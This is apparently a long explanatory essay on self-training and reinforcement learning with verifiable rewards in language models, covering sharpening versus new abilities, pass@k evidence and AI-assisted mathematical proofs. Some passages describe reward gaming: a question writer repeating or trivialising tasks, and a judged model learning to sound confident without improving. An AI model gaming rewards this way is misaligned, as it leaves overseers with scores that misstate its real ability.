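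R-Zero, another system of this kind, has no interpreter. The solver answers each question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, give the reward that the question writer receives:

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

Here p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. The reward is 1 if five out of ten answers agree, 0.2 if nine agree, and 0 if all ten agree. The system subtracts a penalty for near-duplicate questions, since otherwise the writer could keep repeating one suitable question.

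Questions of medium difficulty are useful because they produce a mixture of successes and failures. If a model tries each problem eight times and training compares the attempts, the model learns nothing from a problem that it always solves or never solves. At a success rate of 50 per cent, the eight attempts include both successes and failures 99 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent of the time at a success rate of 2 or 98 per cent. Self-play in a board game provides medium difficulty automatically, because the opponent is always about as good as the player.

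The majority vote in R-Zero depends entirely on the generator's own preferences, so it is not a verifier. The term "self-improvement" covers training loops with and without a verifier. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), requires only that the loop run without continuing human supervision, and explicitly allows outside checkers and teacher models.

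On-Policy Self-Training, which Sick and colleagues published in October 2026, also uses no outside check. It starts from short topic names such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes a question on the topic, a line of reasoning and an answer. It then has to reach the same answer again without seeing its earlier work, both for the original question and for a paraphrase. The procedure discards questions on which the model fails this test and those it gets right on every attempt.

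The remaining questions go to two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. Only the teacher also gets the reasoning and answer for each question. As the student generates a solution, training moves its probabilities at every token towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so one bad batch cannot change them much.

Sick and colleagues tested this on two small Gemma 4 models from Google, alongside their own version of R-Zero and a similar teacher-student method that used human questions and answers. The scores below are average percentages on tests of knowledge, science and common sense. The scores with written reasoning also cover school-level word problems.

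| Model | Before | R-Zero | On-Policy Self-Training | Human questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, answering directly | 38.3 | 41.8 | 45.6 | 46.6 |
| Smaller, with written reasoning | 58.4 | 61.6 | 63.0 | 62.8 |
| Larger, answering directly | 46.1 | 47.0 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| Larger, with written reasoning | 71.3 | 72.9 | 76.0 | 75.3 |

With written reasoning, the models did slightly better on problems they had set themselves than on human ones. But much of the gain in direct answers probably came from making existing abilities easier to use. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the smaller model's direct score rose from 37.5 to 47.7 per cent, but it had already scored 69.9 per cent before this training when it could reason first. The improvement on word problems, from 72.7 to 80.9 per cent, is harder to explain this way because the model could reason in writing both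 before and after the training.

Another test showed that the procedure depended little on correct answers. Sick and colleagues turned off the filters and replaced three quarters of the answers with wrong ones. The smaller model still reached 40.8 per cent on MMLU, while ordinary training on the same answers lowered its score to 33.1. It scored almost the same, 40.6 per cent, when the teacher saw no answer or reasoning at all, so the mostly wrong answers did little harm but probably didn't help much either.

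Some scores also fell. When the smaller model trained on three subjects at once, it lost 4.9 points on a harder mathematics test. Sick and colleagues state that the method can only amplify knowledge a model already has and can't catch an error the model makes consistently.

### Starting with no data at all

All these language models were trained on human text before they began to set problems. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026), Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues removed the human text too. They started two networks, a generator and a learner, from random weights. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language. A computer runs each program to produce a sequence of bytes, and the learner trains to predict those bytes one at a time.

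The difficult part was deciding which programs to reward. Rewarding programs whose output the learner finds hard to predict would favor random bytes, which teach it nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead rewarded a program when learning from its output would change the learner's parameters in the same direction as its recent progress. A sequence that the learner has mastered produces almost no change, and noise produces changes in unrelated directions, so neither earns much reward.

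By round 512 the generator had written a program that produced the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Generating programs at random would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds. The learner got steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and music, although it had never trained on any. After seeing some examples of a task, it could also reverse strings or look up paired items almost perfectly.

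This is some of the best evidence against the idea that everything useful in a language model comes from human writing. The learner had picked up general patterns, such as copying and repetition, that also occur in human data. But the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and artificial sentences from hand-designed grammars were better preparation for text and code. Cowsik and colleagues also used real text and DNA to choose some of the training settings, though not to train the networks. They also stress that a model can't learn facts about a particular world this way.

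### Improvement followed by collapse

Training a model on its own checked output can stop working even when the check is reliable. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on competitive programming problems, using a grader that marked each program right or wrong. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 25 to 81 per cent in the first 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

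The problems and the grader had stayed the same. Lin thinks training first strengthened useful habits and then narrowed the model's output around a few brittle patterns that had earned rewards, until the model lost its more general ability to write code. Penalties meant to keep the parameters from changing too much did not prevent this.

That result came from a single run, but the pattern recurred in others. Lin also repeatedly trained models in ten consecutive stages of 20 steps each. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy typically ended each stage about 17 percentage points below that stage's peak, and it averaged 11.8 per cent after ten stages. Rewarding each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem raised the final average to 20.7 per cent, though the drop within each stage remained just as large. Returning to the best version from each stage and stopping the next stage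 earlier gave 22.2 per cent. Combining this with relative rewards gave only 17.0 per cent, because one of the three runs collapsed in the final stage.

AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test guarded against one part of this problem by preventing a network that had become worse from generating the training games. The test works because playing 400 games takes little compute and directly measures the ability that matters. Developers would have to test a general-purpose model on many abilities, including ones they were not trying to change.

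### How much a model loses by marking its own work

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of an outside check using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ann were lying, Ben would be a knight and his statement would be true, which would make Ann a knight as well. That is a contradiction, so Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes the puzzles harder.

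A Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote several answers to each puzzle and then judged each answer several times. Training made it favour the answers it had usually judged correct. Its accuracy rose from 31.0 to 40.7 per cent after one round. More rounds brought it to 44.1 per cent, and training on easy puzzles before hard ones brought it to 44.8 per cent. When training used the true solutions instead of the model's own judgements, accuracy reached 53.3 per cent. Training on its own judgements therefore produced about three fifths of the gain from using the true solutions.

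The result depended heavily on model size. A model with 1 billion parameters improved only from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent, because its judgements were too poor to help. One with 12 billion parameters reached 52.8 per cent by criticizing and revising its answers over several turns, compared with 53.6 per cent with the true solutions. So a larger model may need an outside check less on a given kind of puzzle. But Qi and colleagues found only modest gains, and sometimes losses, on more realistic reasoning tasks.

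### When there is nothing left to learn

A model that sets its own problems can also run out of useful ones. Liu and colleagues report that the question writer in Absolute Zero tended to produce trivial tasks, such as a program that returns its input unchanged. The interpreter can check the answer to such a task perfectly, but solving it teaches the model nothing. Their slides for the same paper add that a task far too hard for the model gives it only noise to learn from.

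Wang and colleagues saw a system run out of new material in this way when they ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. In each round, they trained a small separate language model on the previous round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the new ones. If it predicted them just as well, the new round had added little. This measure of novelty reached zero in round 3. The main model's accuracy peaked in round 4, levelled off, and began to decline in round 9.

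Stopping in time avoids the decline but doesn't restart progress. To restart it, Liu and colleagues recommend improving the question writer and the judge along with the solver, giving the model more parameters or more time to think, and having it look for new material outside the loop. The third suggestion partly supports the repetition argument, since they hold that a fixed source contains a finite amount to learn. But the new material doesn't have to be a record of anyone's past output, and instrument readings would work just as well.

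### Fields without a cheap check

A self-training loop needs a very large number of verdicts. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero learned from 29 million games. If each verdict had required a one-day laboratory experiment, a thousand laboratories running at once would have needed about 79 years. Tesauro anticipated this difficulty in 1995. A computer can simulate as many games of backgammon as needed, but a program that learns to trade shares may have only a fixed amount of market history, and a robot has to deal with real objects. Tesauro therefore expected progress to come first where a computer could simulate most of the environment.

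The verifier must also be very reliable, especially on hard problems. In the earlier example, the model made 98,000 wrong attempts for every 2,000 correct ones. If the verifier wrongly passes 1 per cent of the wrong attempts, 980 of them enter the training data and make up about a third of it. If the model solves the problems only 0.1 per cent of the time, the same verifier passes 999 wrong answers for every 100 correct ones, so about nine tenths of the data are wrong. A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can be useless for hard ones, where a model has the most to gain.

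A judge's errors do further damage when they follow a pattern. If a judge favours confident-sounding essays, training makes the model sound more confident whether or not its essays improve, and the judge's scores rise. A model that judges its own essays is likely to miss the same errors when judging as when writing. Liu and colleagues report that some systems periodically use true answers to correct the judge, and that performance can fall rapidly without these answers.

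## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or sharpens old ones

The strongest technical form of the repetition argument today is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only makes a model more likely to give answers that its base model could already give. Researchers call this sharpening, as opposed to expansion. The argument is based on the fact that a verifier can mark only the answers a model produces. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RLVR without outside exploration can only "exploit, preserve, or collapse what the base distribution already contains".

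"Could already give" needs a limit, because a base model gives every text some probability. The usual limit is a number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k for a set of problems is the average of these values. So pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 measures how much of the set a model can solve with 256 attempts at each problem.

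Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and a second problem in 2 per cent. After RLVR, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts and eventually solves both problems almost every time.

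The curves can cross only if training has lowered the model's chances on at least one problem. If the trained model had kept its 2 per cent chance on the second problem, it would never have fallen behind. But a crossing doesn't rule out new abilities, since a model could learn to solve five new problems while losing the ability to solve ten old ones.

### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models led when the number of attempts per problem, k, was small, but their base models overtook them as k grew. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six collections of problems, ranging from school word problems to AIME 2024, a competition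 for strong American secondary-school students. The base models moved ahead within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva collection, the share of problems solved at k = 128 was about 9 percentage points higher for the largest base model than for its trained version. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

They also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model through training on 2,000 competition problems:

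| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, most of the improvement at the first attempt was on the training problems themselves, while pass@256 on new problems kept falling.

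These averages could still hide new abilities, so Yue and colleagues compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model had missed. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this test covered only two problems. A similar model that learned from solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every k, so the base model could have learned more than RLVR taught it.

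Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a small replication with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, but its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. With only 30 problems, that fall means the model solved 19 instead of 20. Verma considered this enough evidence to cancel a longer training run, but a difference of one problem could easily be chance.

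Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether published crossings could also be due to chance. Of nine public models tested at the usual limits on answer length, only one narrowly showed a crossing, and none did after Yang corrected for running many tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine. The length limit affected the results because base models often ramble and run out of space. Yang therefore tested four models on 1,060 new problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The two with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between 11 and 63 attempts, while the two with 7 billion showed no reliable loss.

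Where the loss was real, it came from a small minority of problems. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved the first problem 105 times and the second not at all. Across the models Yang studied, 2 to 3 per cent of the problems that the base model could solve were never solved after training, usually because the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. On average, the models got better at hard problems.

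### Why a problem that is never solved teaches nothing

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula that explains why a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. It sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards + ε)

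The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 while each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all eight attempts will fail 99.2 per cent of the time.

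Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, adds a theorem about the problems that the model can solve. In Liu's simplified setting, a model picks one of several strategies at random, and training changes how often it picks each:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(τ × f)

Here f is the share of problems that the strategy solves on average, and τ grows as training continues. Suppose strategy A solves three quarters of the problems, strategy B solves the other quarter, and the model uses each half the time, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. If training moves it to using A 90 per cent of the time, accuracy rises to 70 per cent, but its chance of solving B's problems falls from 50 to 10 per cent. Liu proves that every gain in pass@1 lowers the chance of solving some other problems if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on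 every problem, the gain doesn't lower the chance of solving any of them.

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve. But this follows from Liu's assumption that training can change only how often the model uses a strategy, not how well it carries one out. The argument about failed attempts has a similar gap. A model can't learn to solve a problem from its own failures on it, but it may get better at that problem by practising on others.

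### Long solutions from better steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. A model that gets each of five steps right 30 per cent of the time solves the whole problem only 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If practice on single steps raises the 30 per cent to 70, the model solves the whole problem 16.8 per cent of the time, about 70 times as often, without having practised a five-step problem.

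Researchers invented four small systems of algebra so that models could not have memorized the answers. In one, the model combines two three-letter strings by adding the alphabet positions of their matching letters, counting A as zero and returning to A after Z. ACZ combined with BBC therefore gives BDB. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five.

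Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6 per cent at least one time in eight. Its average success rate on these was about 60 per cent. Success on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps, as the explanation predicts. Training had drawbacks here too, as the Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

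A defender of sharpening can argue that 128 failures don't prove inability. A model with a 0.24 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail 128 times in a row about 73 per cent of the time, but would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues accept that RLVR may add no new knowledge, but they call the result a new ability because the model can now reliably complete chains that it almost never completed before.

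### A few different decisions

If RLVR only made the base model's most probable solutions more common, doing that directly should produce the same gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, using a sampling method that approximately raises the probability of each whole solution to the fourth power. RLVR had raised the model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. On the same problems, the sampling method did no better overall than always taking the base model's most probable next token. On an easier collection, it recovered 18 per cent of the gain from RLVR.

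In a second experiment, the base model wrote the solutions, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the program used the trained model's choice. This replaced about 4 per cent of the tokens, or roughly 250 in an average solution, and recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Most of the replacements were changes of wording, and others turned a conclusion into a check.

Some of the gain required no new ability. Making the base model start every solution with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 per cent of the gain. But rules that inserted "Wait" at certain kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking itself, lowered accuracy to 4.5 per cent, so the trained model seems to have learned when a check is useful.

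These results count against the idea that RLVR only amplifies the outputs that were already most probable under the base model. They are compatible with RLVR teaching the model to choose better among options that were already plausible under the base model. In Verma's model, half of the total change in token probabilities fell on the 5 per cent of tokens where the base model had been least certain. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't prove that training created solutions unavailable to the base model.

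The mixture of the two models also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, the trained model 61.4 per cent and the base model 61.6 per cent. The mixture's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. So a system can benefit from the trained model's better decisions without its narrower range of solutions.

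### Help from a teacher, and longer training

Cai and colleagues tried to make unsolved problems useful for training. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those near the limit of its ability. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, ten it could barely solve and ten slightly too hard for it. After that, they continued with RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty.

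Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The five original models had a combined total of 538 unsolved test problems, and 226 of these became solvable. The total fell only to 350, so the models must also have become unable to solve 38 problems they had solved before.

This shows that a model can get past its earlier limit, but not that RLVR did it alone, since the teacher supplied solutions the model couldn't find. Some of the starting scores are surprisingly low. The original Qwen3-8B solved no AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt and 23.3 per cent in 256 attempts, whereas its base version solved 20 per cent of them at the first attempt in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The set-up may have held the original models back, for example by cutting off long answers, and some of the gain could then come from learning to work within those limits.

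Other researchers expect longer training to expand a model's abilities. The best-known example is ProRL, which trains for more steps on a wider range of tasks and periodically updates the reference model that the trained model must stay close to. ProRL reports that this expands what a model can solve. In Yang's test, however, the ProRL model was one of the two that fell behind their base model, at somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. It was also the model that went from 14 to 105 successes on one AIME problem and from 14 to none on another.

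Yang also trained models directly from one small base model and gave them up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. All four RLVR versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version that learned by imitating example solutions stayed ahead throughout. In this experiment, imitation widened the range of problems the model could solve and RLVR narrowed it, the opposite of what one would expect from the repetition argument.

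### Luck, and abilities too rare to use

With enough attempts, pass@k counts lucky guesses as ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23 per cent chance of solving a given problem within 256 attempts and a 64 per cent chance within 1,024. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024, but they removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning and found the same crossing on the other 18. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. Guessing is much less likely to pass a full set of programming tests, and the curves crossed on programming problems too.

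A model can also succeed too rarely to be useful. If it finds a proof once in a million attempts, it needs about three million attempts for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, and someone still has to pick out the correct one. If training raises the chance to one in two, training has made the model useful, even though the model could occasionally find the proof before. If the untrained model were allowed unlimited attempts, even AlphaGo Zero's training would count only as sharpening, because the random player it started as had a tiny chance of playing any game that the finished program played.

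Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the measure would be meaningless with an astronomical number of attempts, but argue that the number they used was practical. They also explain why language models might differ from AlphaGo Zero. There are so many possible texts that a model has to rely on its base model's tendencies to find any correct answers, and departures from them usually produce nonsense. This is a plausible reason for current RLVR to explore too little, but it doesn't show that better exploration would fail.

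Even a rise in pass@k doesn't settle the dispute. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through training on school word problems. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and its pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, although a rise in pass@256 would be expected if training had added abilities. Their better evidence is that simple classifiers, trained to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, worked about equally well throughout the model's training. The model had apparently not learned to recognize mistakes any better, at least in a form that such classifiers could detect.

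### Experiments that could separate the two views

A fair test would use new problems whose answers are hard to guess, such as programming tasks with thorough tests or proofs that Lean can check. It would also need a generous length limit and many problems, since Yang found that adding problems improves the comparison's reliability more than adding attempts does. Researchers could set aside problems that the base model fails thousands of times, train it on others without a teacher, and see whether it can then solve the ones they set aside. They could also repeat the curriculum experiment with only the teacher's solutions, and then with only the choice of problems, to see which part produced the gain.

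Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only the trained model's self-checks, in the places where it made them, and comparing the results with those from a rule that inserts checks equally often. If checks helped only where the model had placed them, RLVR would have taught it when to use a habit it already had.

The clearest test would extend Wang and colleagues' experiment to chains of 20 steps. A base model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time would complete such a chain about 3.5 times in 100 billion attempts, which is too rare to find in practice. If practice on single steps raised that accuracy to 90 per cent, the trained model should complete about 12 per cent of the chains. It should complete almost none if RLVR can only favour whole solutions that the base model could find in a realistic number of attempts. If the trained model succeeded, a defender of sharpening could still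 say that the base model already knew every step. That might be true, but the sharpening claim would then no longer imply a limit on the length of problems the trained model can solve.

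## Whether AI has produced results that nobody had before

The experiments on reinforcement learning used problems with known answers. A famous open problem is a better test of the repetition argument, because a solution that nobody has found cannot be in the training data, and mathematicians can check a proof.

The problem's fame matters because specialists are much less likely to overlook the solution to a problem they have worked on for decades than the solution to an obscure one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) points out that the literature already contained the solutions. The problems were so obscure that few people had noticed.

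### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12.

Larger grids do better if we count a longer distance and then shrink the grid until that distance is one unit. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point far from the edges has 8 others at a distance of √5, 16 at √65 and 32 at √1105. The count doubles because 65 is 5 × 13 and 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each further prime of the right kind doubles it again. But longer distances need larger grids, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős's grids give about

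n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof gives arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. If C were 1, this value would guarantee more pairs than Erdős's grids only when n had more than 10³⁰ digits, because the extra term in the grids' exponent stays above 0.014 until then.

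The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, which form grids in many dimensions. In suitable systems, each of the fixed primes splits into more and more factors, which create many pairs of points the same distance apart. The proof then projects the high-dimensional grid onto the plane.

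The gain comes from the number of unit distances growing faster than the number of points. Suppose a grid of size f has n points, where n is at most 100^f, and at least 110^f unit distances. Since 110 is about 100^1.02, the grid has at least about n^1.02 unit distances, however large f becomes. The proof needs number systems that can grow without limit while these rates hold, and number theorists already knew how to construct them.

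OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, report that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt and that people then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These nine mathematicians also checked the proof and published a simpler version. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

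### Navier–Stokes with an external force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that part of the fluid reaches infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a group of AI agents had found a blow-up. Smithsonian Magazine describes it as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. The agents also wrote the proof in Lean, so a computer has checked it.

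The solution includes a smooth force that pushes on the fluid from outside. One can choose almost any blow-up and calculate the force that would produce it, but that force would normally become infinite too. The hard part is finding a blow-up for which the force stays smooth. The official problem allows such a force, though Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* calls this a controversial loophole. The result did not settle what happens without a force.

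OpenAI started the work on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI divided the agents into groups that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and got a promising result. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful findings between groups. About 10,000 agents eventually worked on the problem at once.

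The proof took 88 hours and the Lean version another 17, according to OpenAI's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Binder estimates $2.7 million, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson estimates at least $15 million.

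People had supplied much of the approach. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that everyone involved agrees the work built on a method developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and Codex, and had found a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Forkast reports that Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, saw no fundamental obstacle to extending their approach to Navier–Stokes.

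Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. If it had, some of the main ideas could have been in the training data. Awan reports that OpenAI later ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts of the preceding two months, and said that its researchers and agents had not seen the unpublished work. Those two months include the pair's breakthrough in mid-August, but not the whole project. Even if the model did train on the drafts, they did not contain a solution to Navier–Stokes, because Buckmaster and Alpöge did not have one yet. In November, they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

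### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 25 prime numbers up to 100, and primes become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain zeros of what is now called the zeta function all lie on one line. If he was right, the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of x.

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. He chose the problem and guided the search, moving it from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

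The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). No one has to understand the proof for this kind of check. People still need to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, but a statement is far shorter than its proof (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which work on Lean and its main library of mathematics, both endorsed the result.

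It is much harder to tell whether the proof contains new ideas. Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If Tao was right, the proof contains one of these, but mathematicians have not yet worked out which.

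Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, Masullo and an AI-assisted mathematician reached the same result at about the same time.

More results followed in December. Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology.

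### How many problems AI has solved

Three cases could be lucky exceptions, so the totals matter as well. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give these figures:

| | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems covered by the release | 372 |
| Of these, fully solved | 63% |
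| Solved only in special cases | 27% |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Settled by a counterexample | 21% |

The model therefore fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it received. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

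Binder looked at how many important problems had fallen. He ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them, then counted how many mathematicians or AI systems had resolved:

| Rank | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 |

In about six months, 32 of the top 100 problems were resolved, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Frequent mentions show that a problem gets attention, not that it is deep. Some of the recent proofs may turn out to be wrong, but several errors would hardly change the comparison.

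### New ideas or new combinations

These results refute the claim that AI cannot produce mathematics that is new to the world. Someone who believes AI only recombines its training data can still reply that the ideas behind the results are old.

The unit distance proof partly supports this reply. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Alon and colleagues trace its main tools to earlier work. Number theorists had already built the families of number systems that the proof needs, and had used similar families to construct codes and pack spheres. They had also used a similar argument to find numbers with the right properties.

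The main new step was to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes fixed. Sawin explains why an expert might never have tried this. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to fix one larger number system and use more and more primes. Every such system gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered using larger and larger systems, but he found the idea daunting because such constructions are hard to follow and often fail.

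The nine mathematicians differ on how much credit this step deserves. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts could have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, but that they would have had no particular reason to look. Arul Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". These opinions are compatible, since an idea that experts could have had is still original if none of them had it. Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one kind of creativity.

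Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how difficult such an idea is. Suppose an expert needs a hint of k bits to find a proof, and then needs time t to work out the rest. Leaving some refinements aside, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

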